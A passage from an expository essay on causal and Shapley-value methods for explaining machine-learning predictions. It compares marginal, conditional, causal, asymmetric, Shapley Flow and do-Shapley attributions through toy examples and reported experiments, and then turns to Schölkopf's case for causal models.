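Conditional scores have a different weakness. They depend on which columns we include in the explanation. If the clinic explains the same program with the first column alone, x₁ gets ½. Adding the unused copy reduces its score to ¼, though neither the program nor the patient has changed. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Hugh Chen and colleagues show the same effect with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received a conditional score and the other features became less important.

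The same property may help detect bias. Suppose a lender removes race from its model, but the model partly reconstructs it from other features. Race then has a marginal score of zero, but its conditional score can reveal the connection. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* also warns that scores based on unrealistic inputs can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive features. Chen and colleagues grant that ordinary correlation analysis would also find the features that stand in for race.

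### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal rule (true to the model) for understanding a particular program and the conditional rule (true to the data) for learning about a natural process. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one after another, starting from the top of each ranking. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

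As in the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, the way the test is scored favours the marginal rule. In a logistic regression, a feature's marginal score, measured in log odds, equals the fall in log odds when that feature moves to its average. Ranking features by this score therefore puts the most effective replacements first, as Chen and colleagues explain. The test also lets applicants change one entry without changing the others. Real applicants may not be able to do this, since paying off a debt, for example, can change several entries at once.

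Chen and colleagues' experiment on learning about nature is more informative. They took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to select only a few genes from a correlated group. When they ranked the genes by conditional values, the top of the ranking contained more of the 40 true genes than when they used marginal values, whatever the cutoff. This may be because the Lasso sometimes selects the wrong gene from a group, and conditional values give some of the credit to the right one.

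But changing the model gave a similar benefit. An Elastic Net is a related linear method that spreads its weights over correlated features. With it, the marginal values recovered true genes about as well as the conditional values did with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

Conditional values are also "true to the data" only in the sense that they reflect its correlations. They can help a biologist list candidate genes, but they don't identify the causes. In the plant example, genes A and B are independent, so both rules give each gene a score of 2 in a plant where both are at 12. The breeder can't tell from either rule's scores that knocking out gene B is useless. The leukaemia test had no equivalent of the hidden regulator Z, because Chen and colleagues built the response entirely from genes they had measured.

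### Staying near the data

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that sets features by intervention but ignores unrealistic results. For a region Z of realistic inputs, they define

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

In practice, one trains a second model to recognise realistic inputs, generates the same altered rows as before, and averages f over only the rows that this model classifies as realistic. If two models' outputs differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, so a developer can't manipulate the scores by changing f outside Z.

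Taufiq and colleagues tested their restricted interventional values on a model that used only x₁, one of two features with a correlation of 0.85. The restricted values wrongly ranked x₂ above x₁ for 4% of 500 points, compared with over 30% for conditional values. They then altered the model outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Unrestricted interventional values now ranked x₂ first for more than half of the points, compared with about 10% for restricted values. In the test with the Florida defendants, the restricted values ranked race first for most people and never ranked an invented column first.

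However, a restricted average is no longer a pure intervention. A larger Z brings the scores closer to the unrestricted ones and makes them easier to manipulate, and a smaller Z does the reverse. The compromise fails in the clinic example, where the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we set x₂ to 1 and discard unrealistic rows, only (1, 1) remains. Then v({2}) = 1, and the scores go back to ¼ and ¼, which gives credit to the unused column. When features correlate perfectly, no choice of Z can make the scores insensitive to impossible inputs and also give an unused copy a score of zero. The programs x₁ and x₂ return the same output for every patient, so a method that uses only real patients' data has to give them the same scores.

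Rozenfeld traces the whole dispute to missing causal information. With two features, a Shapley value averages over the two orders in which they can be added. If x₁ causes x₂, one could argue that x₁ should always come first and be credited with its effect on x₂. In the clinic, x₁ would then get ½ and x₂ would get 0. If x₂ causes x₁, the scores would be 0 and ½. The conditional Shapley values, ¼ and ¼, are the average of these two answers. Rozenfeld shows that this holds for any model with two features, and concludes that the conditional rule is "fundamentally unsound" because it treats each correlation as causation in both directions at once. The marginal rule ignores any causal links between the features and counts only the direct paths from the inputs to the output.

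The algebra is right, but I think the conclusion is too strong. An analyst can use conditional values to describe how informative each feature is about the output without believing that either feature causes the other. Rozenfeld's result counts against reading conditional values as effects. It also shows that the marginal rule is a complete account only if the question is about the program alone. Anyone who wants to credit a feature for its influence on other features needs to know which features cause which, and neither the data nor the model provides this information.

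### Changing one input at a time

The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence plots in 2001. To draw one for a feature, we set that feature to the same value in every row of the data, average the model's outputs, and repeat this for a range of values. The curve's height at x₁ is therefore v({1}) under the marginal rule.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this matches Pearl's formula for interventions in the world, which the plant example used for do(B = b). With the other features, C, in place of the regulator Z,

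Partial dependence: Σ_c p(c) · f(x₁, c)
Pearl's adjustment: E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ_c p(c) · E[Y | x₁, c]

Here Y is the real outcome, such as a patient's illness or a house's price. The two lines match if f(x₁, c) is close to the true average of Y for cases with those features, so the model must predict well.

Pearl's formula requires C to meet two conditions, known together as the back-door criterion. No feature in C may be an effect of X₁, and the features in C must block every "back-door path", a chain of arrows between X₁ and Y that begins with an arrow into X₁. Such paths usually come from common causes. In the plant example, the path B ← Z → Y stays open because nobody measured the regulator Z, so the partial dependence plot for gene B rises by one centimetre per unit, although activating the gene would have no effect on the plant.

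Zhao and Hastie apply the idea to data on 506 areas around Boston to see whether air pollution lowers house prices. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or distance from the centre, and that these features block all the back-door paths. Plots from three different kinds of model suggest that prices hardly change as nitrogen oxides increase, until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is a real effect or the result of a confounder they did not account for.

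Their data on cars show why C must not include variables that X₁ affects. Japanese cars go much further on a gallon than American ones, partly because American cars have larger engines. Where a car comes from affects its engine size, so a plot that holds engine size fixed leaves out that part of the effect and shows a much smaller difference between the countries. The remaining difference may be interesting as a direct effect, but it isn't the total effect of origin. Zhao and Hastie recommend these plots for suggesting causal hypotheses, and say they should not replace randomised experiments or carefully designed observational studies.

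Zhao (2024) adds in a later talk, *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…”*, that the condition about confounders holds automatically if the outcome is the program's output, since only the inputs affect f. The formula also requires the data to contain enough cases with each combination of values, so impossible inputs are a problem here too.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, reached a similar calculation by treating a neural network as a structural causal model, in which each layer of neurons causes the next. They leave out the hidden layers by substituting one equation into another, until only inputs and outputs remain. The average causal effect of setting input i to the value α is then

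ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ

where the baseline is the average of the first term over all values α in the feature's range. They assume that the inputs do not cause one another, though the inputs may share hidden causes, as neighbouring pixels do. Setting one input then leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. The expectation is the same as in a partial dependence plot, so the attribution is simply the height of that curve above its own average.

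Running the network on the full training data for every α would be slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the expectation. They compute the output at the average input, with xᵢ set to α, and add a correction based on the network's second derivatives and the covariances of the other inputs. They do this for several values of α, then fit a polynomial to the results to estimate the effect of any other value.

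These scores need not add up to the prediction, and each feature has a single curve for all cases, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues count as an advantage over Integrated Gradients. That method adds up a feature's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. For f = ab and the baseline (2, 2), it gives a about 3.5 at the point (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100). They consider this misleading because a is 3 both times, but raising a from 2 to 3 does add more to the product when b is 100 than when b is 5. Averaging can also hide an input's effect. If a and b each average zero, the expected product is zero whatever value a is set to, so both inputs have an average causal effect of zero in this model. Shapley values avoid this because they also include what each feature adds once others are known.

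The experiments are encouraging but small. In one, only the first three entries of a long sequence determined the correct label, and a network learned to predict it with 98.94% accuracy. Integrated Gradients gave all three entries positive scores, whereas the average causal effect gave the third entry zero. To check these scores, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced each entry with random noise in a million test sequences. This changed the network's prediction 1,956 times for the first entry, 9 times for the second and never for the third. The network apparently did not use the third entry, so the zero correctly described the model, though not the rule that generated the labels. Another experiment provided little evidence because it compared only one abnormal aircraft landing with one normal landing. Their scores for the abnormal landing matched the flight recorder's report, while Integrated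 Gradients showed no clear difference.

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, object that this method requires access to the inside of a neural network. They propose estimating the effects from a sample of inputs and outputs, using the statistical techniques that epidemiologists use when they can't run an experiment. They treat each input in turn like a medical treatment and weight the cases to remove its correlation with the other inputs. Their approach assumes, among other things, that there are no unobserved confounders. It could help someone who has only a log of past predictions. But anyone who can run the network can set its inputs directly and average the results, without access to its internals or a correction for confounding.

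All these methods change one input and hold the others fixed, so they miss effects that pass through other inputs. Zhao's talk gives an example. Let X₁ and X₂ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let the program return x₂. Editing x₁ never changes the output. Now suppose instead that X₂ is produced by multiplying X₁ by another independent random sign. The data have the same distribution, but flipping X₁ in the world now flips X₂ and therefore the output. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the average causal effect to such cases by splitting it into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. In Zhao's example the whole effect is indirect, but to calculate it we need to know that X₁ causes X₂.

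## Attributions that use a causal graph of the features

On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature in Washington, D.C., was about 13 °C. A model trained on the city's bike-sharing records predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal Shapley values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13 °C is cool for early October and mild for December. The method can't account for this difference because it sets temperature and time of year separately, as if neither affected the other.

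Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use these two days to argue that attributions should account for how the features cause one another. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, make the same point with an example about salaries. An employee's education affects their seniority, but the marginal rule ignores this effect when it fills in seniority. The conditional rule uses the link, but it also adjusts the employee's expected age, even though receiving a degree doesn't change a person's age.

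### Setting a feature in the world

Heskes and colleagues define the value of a set of known features as

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues started from the same formula and arrived at the marginal rule, because they applied the intervention to the program's input fields, which don't affect one another. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real features, which may. Typing a different date into the program leaves the temperature field as it was, but a real change of season would change the weather. A causal Shapley value therefore fills in the missing features as they would be if someone had set the known ones in the world. If the graph is complete and no common causes are hidden, the missing features M have the distribution

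P(x_M | do(x_S)) = Π over j in M of P(xⱼ | parents of j)

So the software goes through the missing features in causal order and draws each one given its direct causes.

In a simple example, a red lamp (x₁) and a green lamp (x₂) are always both on or both off, each half of the time. A program reads only the green lamp, so f = x₂. Both lamps are on now, so the output is 1, compared with an average of ½. Several wirings would produce the same data. The green lamp might have a sensor that turns it on when the red lamp is on, the red lamp might have a sensor for the green one, or a single switch might control both.

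The wiring affects only v({red}). The other values are fixed at v(∅) = ½, v({green}) = 1 and v({red, green}) = 1. If the red lamp controls the green one, turning on the red lamp also turns on the green, so v({red}) = 1. These are the same values that the conditional rule gave for the clinic's two identical columns, and each lamp gets an attribution of ¼.

If the green lamp controls the red one, or a switch controls both, turning on the red lamp by hand doesn't affect the green one. Then v({red}) = ½, as under the marginal rule, so the red lamp gets an attribution of 0 and the green one gets ½.

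The program, the data and the case are the same each time, and only the causal graph differs, so someone who doesn't know which graph is right can't work out which scores are correct.

Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose the features in S are already set and feature i comes next. First give feature i its actual value but don't let the other missing features, X_R, respond to it. The change in the average output is the direct effect. Then let them respond, and the further change is the indirect effect:

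direct = E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ] − v(S)
indirect = v(S ∪ {i}) − E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Suppose the red lamp controls the green one and comes first in the ordering. Its direct effect is ½ − ½ = 0, since the program doesn't read the red lamp, and its indirect effect is 1 − ½ = ½. If it comes second, both effects are 0. The red lamp's score of ¼ is therefore entirely indirect, while the green lamp's ¼ is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values have no indirect part.

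For the bike data, Heskes and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees on a time trend, two variables for the time of year and four for the weather. They assumed that the date can affect the weather but not the reverse. The marginal scores gave most of the credit to temperature, while the causal scores gave the season much more credit for busy summers and quiet winters. For the two days at 13 °C, the causal scores credited both season and temperature, and the explanations for the two days differed. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanations more natural, but they didn't test them on users and say this should be done.

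Their method doesn't require a complete graph. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the remaining correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. For example, if obesity and sleep apnoea go together because of a shared genetic predisposition, setting one wouldn't change the other, but it would if they make each other worse. *shapr* (2025) describes software for R and Python that calculates these scores, though the user still has to supply the order and the judgement about common causes.

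### Putting root causes first

Another approach restricts the orders in which features can arrive. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep the conditional rule but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If the red lamp controls the green one, the only remaining order is red, then green. The red lamp gets all the credit, ½, even though the program never reads it, and the green one gets 0, as in the clinic when the first column always came first. This breaks Shapley's symmetry condition, which requires equal shares for interchangeable players. Under the conditional rule, the two lamps are equally informative about the output, so symmetry would require ¼ for each. Frye and colleagues drop that condition and keep the other three. They argue that if one feature completely determines another, a user may want to give all the importance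 to the cause.

The table gives the scores for the red and green lamps, in that order.

| Wiring | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red controls green | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | ½, 0 |
| Green controls red | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ | 0, ½ | 0, ½ |
| One switch controls both | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ |

The bottom row illustrates an objection by Heskes and colleagues. When a hidden common cause links two features, neither has to come first, so the asymmetric method gives the same scores as the ordinary conditional method. The red lamp then gets credit although turning it on would change nothing.

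Frye and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that used census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric score, which accounted for roughly 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Those 3 points matter more than they may seem to, because predicting the more common income class for everyone would already be right 76% of the time. The network apparently got much of its information about sex from features such as occupation and marital status. An auditor who looked only for direct use of sex could easily miss this.

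Frye and colleagues also reversed the order to look for discrimination, using two simulations of university admissions. In the first, men got in more often (62% of men and 38% of women) because more women applied to the competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and the rates were similar (64% and 36%). They put the department before gender, so that gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Gender's score vanished only in the simulation without referrals. The test relies on a prior judgement that it is fair for gender to affect admission through the choice of department.

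### Credit for arrows

Causal Shapley values depend on how many links of a causal chain are included as features. If we add a blue lamp that controls the red one, which in turn controls the green, then turning on any of the three guarantees an output of 1. They therefore share the difference of ½ equally, and each gets ⅙. The green lamp's score falls from ¼ to ⅙, although the program reads it exactly as before.

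*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by giving credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. Each arrow carries a value from a cause to its effect. Every variable starts at its value in a baseline case. The algorithm then follows one path after another from the root causes to the output, updating each variable as the new values reach it. When a path reaches the output, every arrow on it gets credit for the change in the output. An arrow's final score is its average credit over the orders in which the algorithm can explore the paths.

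With three lamps and baselines drawn from the data, the arrows from blue to red, from red to green, and from green to the output each get ½. Any arrows from the blue or red lamp straight to the output get zero. The scores show that the program reads only the green lamp and that the influence began with the blue one. They add up to ½ across any cut that separates the root causes from the output, but not over the whole graph.

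Wang and colleagues prove that theirs is the only method to satisfy four conditions. Three are versions of Shapley's: the credits across each cut sum to the total change, an arrow that never makes a difference gets zero, and the credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the individual models' credits. The fourth is that an arrow gets the same credit whichever cut one uses to calculate it.

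Wang and colleagues tested the scores on linear models by comparing them with the true direct and indirect effects, using randomly generated graphs and a nutrition survey of 9,932 people. Ordinary SHAP had no error for direct effects, but its average error for indirect effects was 0.8 on the survey and 1.1 on the random graphs. Asymmetric Shapley values had errors for both kinds of effect, and Shapley Flow had none. Since the "true" effects came from the same graph that Shapley Flow used, this shows that the algorithm works as intended, given the graph. They drew the survey's graph themselves, from what they call a limited understanding of the causes, and describe it as an oversimplification.

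An example from the survey is a stronger argument for using some causal knowledge. One person's age got a conditional score of −0.26, as though it protected them from an early death. Ordinary SHAP gave 0.1 and the asymmetric method 0.16. The conditional score was negative because the person's blood magnesium was typical of someone older, so in orders where magnesium came first, learning their actual age lowered the predicted risk. We can rule out those orders without a detailed graph, because magnesium can't change a person's age.

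### Attributing the outcome

None of these scores would have helped the breeder with the two genes. Interventions on gene B don't affect gene A, and the model is still f = a + b, so causal Shapley values give each gene 2, just as marginal values do. A causal graph of the features doesn't correct the model's mistake about gene B, because the method still explains f.

Jung and colleagues changed this in 2022 with do-Shapley values, which replace the model's output with the real outcome Y:

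v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

For a plant with both genes at 12, v(∅) = v({B}) = 20, since activating gene B does not affect height, and v({A}) = v({A, B}) = 22. Gene A gets 2 cm and gene B gets 0, which is what the breeder needed to know. The scores sum to 2 cm rather than 4 because they no longer have to add up to the difference between the model's prediction of 24 cm and the baseline of 20 cm.

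The breeder doesn't have to carry out every intervention if the graph and the observed data determine the results. In the salary example, Pearl's adjustment formula gives the effect of education from ordinary records by averaging over age. But Jung and colleagues' approach needs a formula for each set of features, with separately trained models for its terms, and there are up to 2^d sets. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model, with the known graph, to reproduce the observed data, and then carry out all the interventions in that model. The equations it learns may differ from the real ones, but if the graph and the data determine a result, any model that has the right graph and reproduces the data exactly will give that result.

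Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, reduce the work further. If every route from the other features to Y passes through X₃, then setting X₃ together with any of the others has the same effect as setting X₃ alone. Their algorithm finds these duplicates and evaluates each distinct case once. The number of distinct cases ranges from about d for the simplest graphs to 2^d for the worst. They also prove that if the effect of each single feature can be worked out from observational data, so can the effect of every combination, so a researcher has to check only d interventions for this.

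The check could well fail for the breeder. If she already knows that no arrow runs from gene B to height, gene B gets an attribution of zero, but she doesn't need the method. If she isn't sure and also suspects an unmeasured regulator, no formula can determine whether the arrow exists, and she still has to knock out the gene.

### Removing collider effects

The features are often effects of the outcome being predicted, as fever is an effect of flu. Intervening on them doesn't change the outcome, so their do-Shapley values are all zero. These values are correct, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which symptoms are informative.

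Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a method for such cases. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading equals 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, but glucose is a collider, a common effect of both, so among patients with the same high reading, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as though it protected against diabetes.

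The cc-Shapley method observes the feature that it is scoring but sets the other features by intervention. In place of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), it averages

E[ Y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

When the method scores breakfast, it fixes the glucose level by intervention. The fixed level carries no information about the disease, so breakfast gets a score of zero. When the method scores glucose, it still uses the size of the breakfast to correct the glucose reading.

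The two microphones work the same way. At the readings (3, 2), if we treat the second reading as the hum itself, it is a cause of the first. The first microphone then gets 1.25, as it did under the conditional rule. The second adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 instead of −0.25, and its information now counts towards the first. However, the scores no longer sum to the output of 1. They also depend on what we take the intervention to change. If it overwrites only the second recording and leaves the real hum unchanged, the first microphone gets 1.5.

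Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features. In each, they measured how strongly one feature was related to the target, alone and with a second feature taken into account. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often greatly changed the strength of the relationship, but setting it by intervention left the relationship unchanged. On real measurements of eight proteins, the method also removed some of the differences between the Shapley scores and the simple one-protein associations. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the correct scores for the proteins.

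This method always gives an uninformative feature zero, which meets Haufe and colleagues' requirement that important features have a statistical association with the target. But gene B is associated with height, so it still gets 2. A zero for the second microphone also doesn't mean that the program would work equally well without it.

### Learning the graph from data

All of these methods need causal knowledge, and most papers on them assume that an expert can supply it. *Causal SHAP* tries to infer it from the data with the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes a connection if the two variables are independent, or become independent when others are held fixed. It then looks for common effects, called colliders, which it can recognise because their causes are independent until the effect is held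 fixed. It uses these to work out the direction of as many connections as it can.

The PC algorithm usually leaves some connections without a direction. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each effect under each graph that fits the data, and *Causal SHAP* uses the mean of these estimates. If the data cover only the two lamps, the effect of red on green could be 1 or 0, and the mean of ½ is wrong for every possible wiring. The PC algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it excludes the possibility that a single switch controls both lamps.

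In the plant example, the PC algorithm would infer the wrong graph. The two genes are independent and each correlates with height, which is the pattern of a collider, so the algorithm would draw arrows from both genes to height. More data would only make the result look more certain, because the error comes from the hidden regulator and not from chance. *Causal SHAP* leaves hidden variables to future work and names FCI as an algorithm that allows for them.

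The method then multiplies each feature's contribution by that feature's share of the total causal strength, and rescales the results to sum to the prediction's difference from the average. This counts the same strength twice. For example, if f = 2x₁ + x₂ matches the real outcome and the two features are independent causes with an average of zero, their contributions at (1, 1) are 2 and 1. Multiplying these by ⅔ and ⅓ and rescaling gives 2.4 and 0.6, though there was no correlation to correct.

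In one test, the researchers simulated lung cancer risk as 2 × smoking + 1.2 × stress plus noise. Coffee drinking depended on smoking and stress but had no effect on the risk. *Causal SHAP* gave coffee a score of zero, while Kernel SHAP, a common version of SHAP, gave it 1.95. Causal SHAP's scores for smoking and stress were also closest to a reference, with a total squared error of 0.017 against 1.64 for the next best method. (The paper labels these figures root mean squared errors.) But the reference scores came from ordinary SHAP after someone had removed the misleading feature by hand, so the test measures agreement with another attribution method.

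The results on real patients were much closer. The researchers added features one by one, from most to least important, and measured how well the model could tell patients apart (0.5 is chance). For irritable bowel syndrome, *Causal SHAP* scored 0.8594 and conditional Shapley values 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, *Causal SHAP* scored 0.6271 and Kernel SHAP 0.6263. The standard deviations across five runs were around 0.02, so these differences are little evidence that *Causal SHAP* is better.

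Stronger assumptions can determine the direction of more arrows. Martin and Haufe used an algorithm that finds every direction if the effects are linear, the noise isn't normally distributed and no relevant variables are hidden. They designed their simulated data to meet those conditions. Frye and colleagues warn that discovery methods vary widely in performance, so they wanted an attribution method that could use a few arrows that people are sure of.

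### What a wrong arrow does

In the lamp example, reversing one arrow moves a quarter of a point from one lamp to the other, half of the total to be explained. Asymmetric scores can change even if the added arrow has no strength. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a program that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. If we then declare that x₁ comes before x₂ but has no effect on it, the data and the program stay the same, but the asymmetric scores become 0 for x₁ and ½ for x₂, because knowing x₁ alone does not help predict the output. Causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each.

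This makes causal Shapley values safer when someone mistakenly adds an arrow between unrelated features. It doesn't protect against an arrow that points the wrong way between strongly correlated features, which are the ones people wanted a causal method for. Where experts disagree about an arrow, it would be sensible to calculate the scores under each graph and report how far they differ.

### Whether the scores still describe the model

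Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, distinguishes asking why a model predicted cancer from asking what caused it to predict cancer. In one example, smoking can cause cancer, and a program predicts shortness of breath from cancer alone. For a smoker with cancer, the marginal score for smoking is 0 and the causal score is 0.0102. The causal score is small because smoking raises the chance of cancer by only about two percentage points in this example. Both scores are right, but the causal score would rise if the same program were used in a population where smoking caused cancer more often.

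A causal Shapley value therefore describes the program together with the part of the world that produces its inputs. Wang and colleagues explain this in terms of the boundary of the "model". If the boundary includes only the program, only the green lamp matters, but if it also includes the wiring, the red lamp can matter too.

Direct effects still depend partly on causal relations in the world, not only on the program. The green lamp's direct effect is ½ if the red lamp doesn't control it and ¼ if it does, because in half of the orders the red lamp has then already turned the green one on. Shapley Flow does better here, because it gives the arrow from the green lamp to the output ½ in both cases.

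Of these methods, *Causal SHAP* departs furthest from describing what the trained model computes. It gave coffee a score of zero because coffee doesn't cause cancer, but the marginal method in the same comparison gave coffee 1.82. Apart from sampling error, a marginal score can be that far from zero only if the trained model uses the feature. Someone who corrected a mistake in the coffee column would therefore see the predicted risk change, which they wouldn't expect from a causal score of zero.

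## Schölkopf's case for causal models, and what it offers explanation

Causal Shapley values and related methods use causal knowledge only to explain a model that has already learned associations. Bernhard Schölkopf, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, would rather change what the model learns. Schölkopf's *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) makes this argument, and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), by Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, makes it at greater length.

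### Mechanisms that stay the same

The argument begins with a weakness of ordinary machine learning, which relies on new cases coming from the same source as the training data. As long as they do, enough data will lead to good predictions, but nothing guarantees this when conditions change. A vision system whose training images show cows mostly in pastures may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

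Acting on a prediction also changes the conditions. Suppose a web shop notices that people who buy laptop rucksacks tend to buy laptops, so it recommends a laptop to a customer looking for a rucksack. She probably already has a laptop. The association is equally strong in both directions, since knowing about either purchase reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount. But the causal effect runs only from owning a laptop to wanting a rucksack.

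The second premise is that the world consists of separate causal mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes. Schölkopf's example is a set of weather stations with their altitude A and average temperature T. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting up the data:

P(A, T) = P(A) · P(T | A)
P(A, T) = P(T) · P(A | T)

In the first line, P(A) describes the terrain and P(T | A) describes the physics that makes high places cold. Austria and Switzerland differ in terrain, but the physics is the same, so a P(T | A) learned in one country should roughly hold in the other. In the second line, both factors mix terrain and physics, and both change at the border. With more variables, the causal split has one factor for each mechanism:

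P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) · … · P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

Schölkopf calls the general claim the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables themselves may still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are.

A further hypothesis, sparse mechanism shift, is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. If so, a system that stores mechanisms separately can adapt to a new setting by relearning the few that differ. It can also answer "what if" questions by replacing one mechanism and recalculating the outcome.

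In the plant example, suppose the breeder moves to a region where the regulator Z has three times its former variance. Only the mechanism that produces Z has changed, so the equations for the two genes and for height still hold. But the best prediction of height from the genes changes from a + b to a + 1.5b − 5, because Z now accounts for three quarters of any excess in gene B instead of half. The equations also give the right answer if someone knocks out gene B.

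A predictor that used only the real cause, 10 + a, would be right on average under both changes, but it can be less accurate than a + b. If U_Y is negligible, its mean squared error is twice that of a + b on the original plants and three times as large in the new region, even if nobody has updated the old formula. The causal predictor does better only when the link between B and Z breaks, as it does in the knock-out. This fits the goal that Schölkopf and colleagues set, which is to minimize a predictor's worst-case error over all the interventions that someone considers possible.

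The principle of independent mechanisms leads to a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. If the inputs cause the label, their distribution contains no information about the mechanism that produces the label, so the unlabelled examples shouldn't help. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, they might help. Schölkopf's group published this prediction in 2011, and he reports that their later analysis of published benchmark studies supported it. Sparse mechanism shift is harder to test because it only describes what usually happens, so an exception, such as a recession that changes how people earn, spend and repay all at once, doesn't refute it.

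Schölkopf and colleagues also consider the objection that a huge model trained on sufficiently varied data might learn the effects of interventions without any causal design. They grant that bigger models often do well on tests under changed conditions. But they reply that nobody can check in advance whether the data were varied enough, so the error under a new kind of change could be arbitrarily large. Machine learning has since mostly pursued bigger models, with great success. That success weakens the practical case for designing models around mechanisms, but it doesn't make the big models easier to explain.

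### A question mark over insight

Both articles include a table that compares four kinds of model. The first is a physical model, usually a set of differential equations, which can be used to predict under fixed conditions, predict after a change or an intervention, answer counterfactual questions and gain physical insight. A structural causal model supports interventions and counterfactuals. A causal graphical model, which has a causal graph and probabilities but no equations, supports interventions but not counterfactuals. The last is a statistical model, which can only be used to predict under fixed conditions.

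The last column shows whether a model can be learned from data. Only the statistical model has a "yes" there, and the other three have question marks. Both kinds of causal model also have a question mark under "physical insight".

That second question mark seems right. An equation that gives temperature from altitude predicts what a weather station would record if someone moved it uphill. But the equation doesn't include air pressure, so it doesn't explain why the air is colder higher up.

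Schölkopf's two articles claim much less about transparency than advocates of causal explanation, such as Karimi in the 2026 position paper, often hope for. Their arguments concern robustness, transfer to new tasks and reasoning about interventions. The word "explainable" appears only in a list of qualities that a meaningful representation might have, beside "robust" and "fair".

A robust model can still be opaque. Schölkopf and colleagues allow the structural equations to be neural networks. For example, one network might predict how a drug changes blood pressure, and another how blood pressure changes the risk of a stroke. Doctors would know what each network is for and could say that the drug affects stroke risk through blood pressure, but this would not help them understand how either network computes its prediction.

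An example from astronomy shows that knowing what the parts are for can still be valuable. NASA's Kepler space telescope initially watched 150,000 stars for the slight dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front of one. The measurements were noisy, and stars light years apart shared some of the noise. Schölkopf and collaborators reasoned that such stars can't affect one another, so the shared noise had to come from the telescope. They predicted each star's brightness from that of many other stars and subtracted the prediction from the measurement. After a technical fault made the telescope less precise, an extended version of the method found 36 candidate planets, and astronomers later confirmed 21 of them.

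The other stars serve the same purpose as the second microphone. A feature attribution would give them large scores even though they have nothing to do with the planet, and the causal graph shows why a good method uses them.

### Finding the variables

The telescope's data came with obvious variables, one brightness per star. Many kinds of data don't. A photograph consists of pixels and a restaurant review consists of words, but a useful explanation would mention the cow or the quality of the food. Causal representation learning tries to find such variables from the raw data. Schölkopf and colleagues write the problem as

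X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

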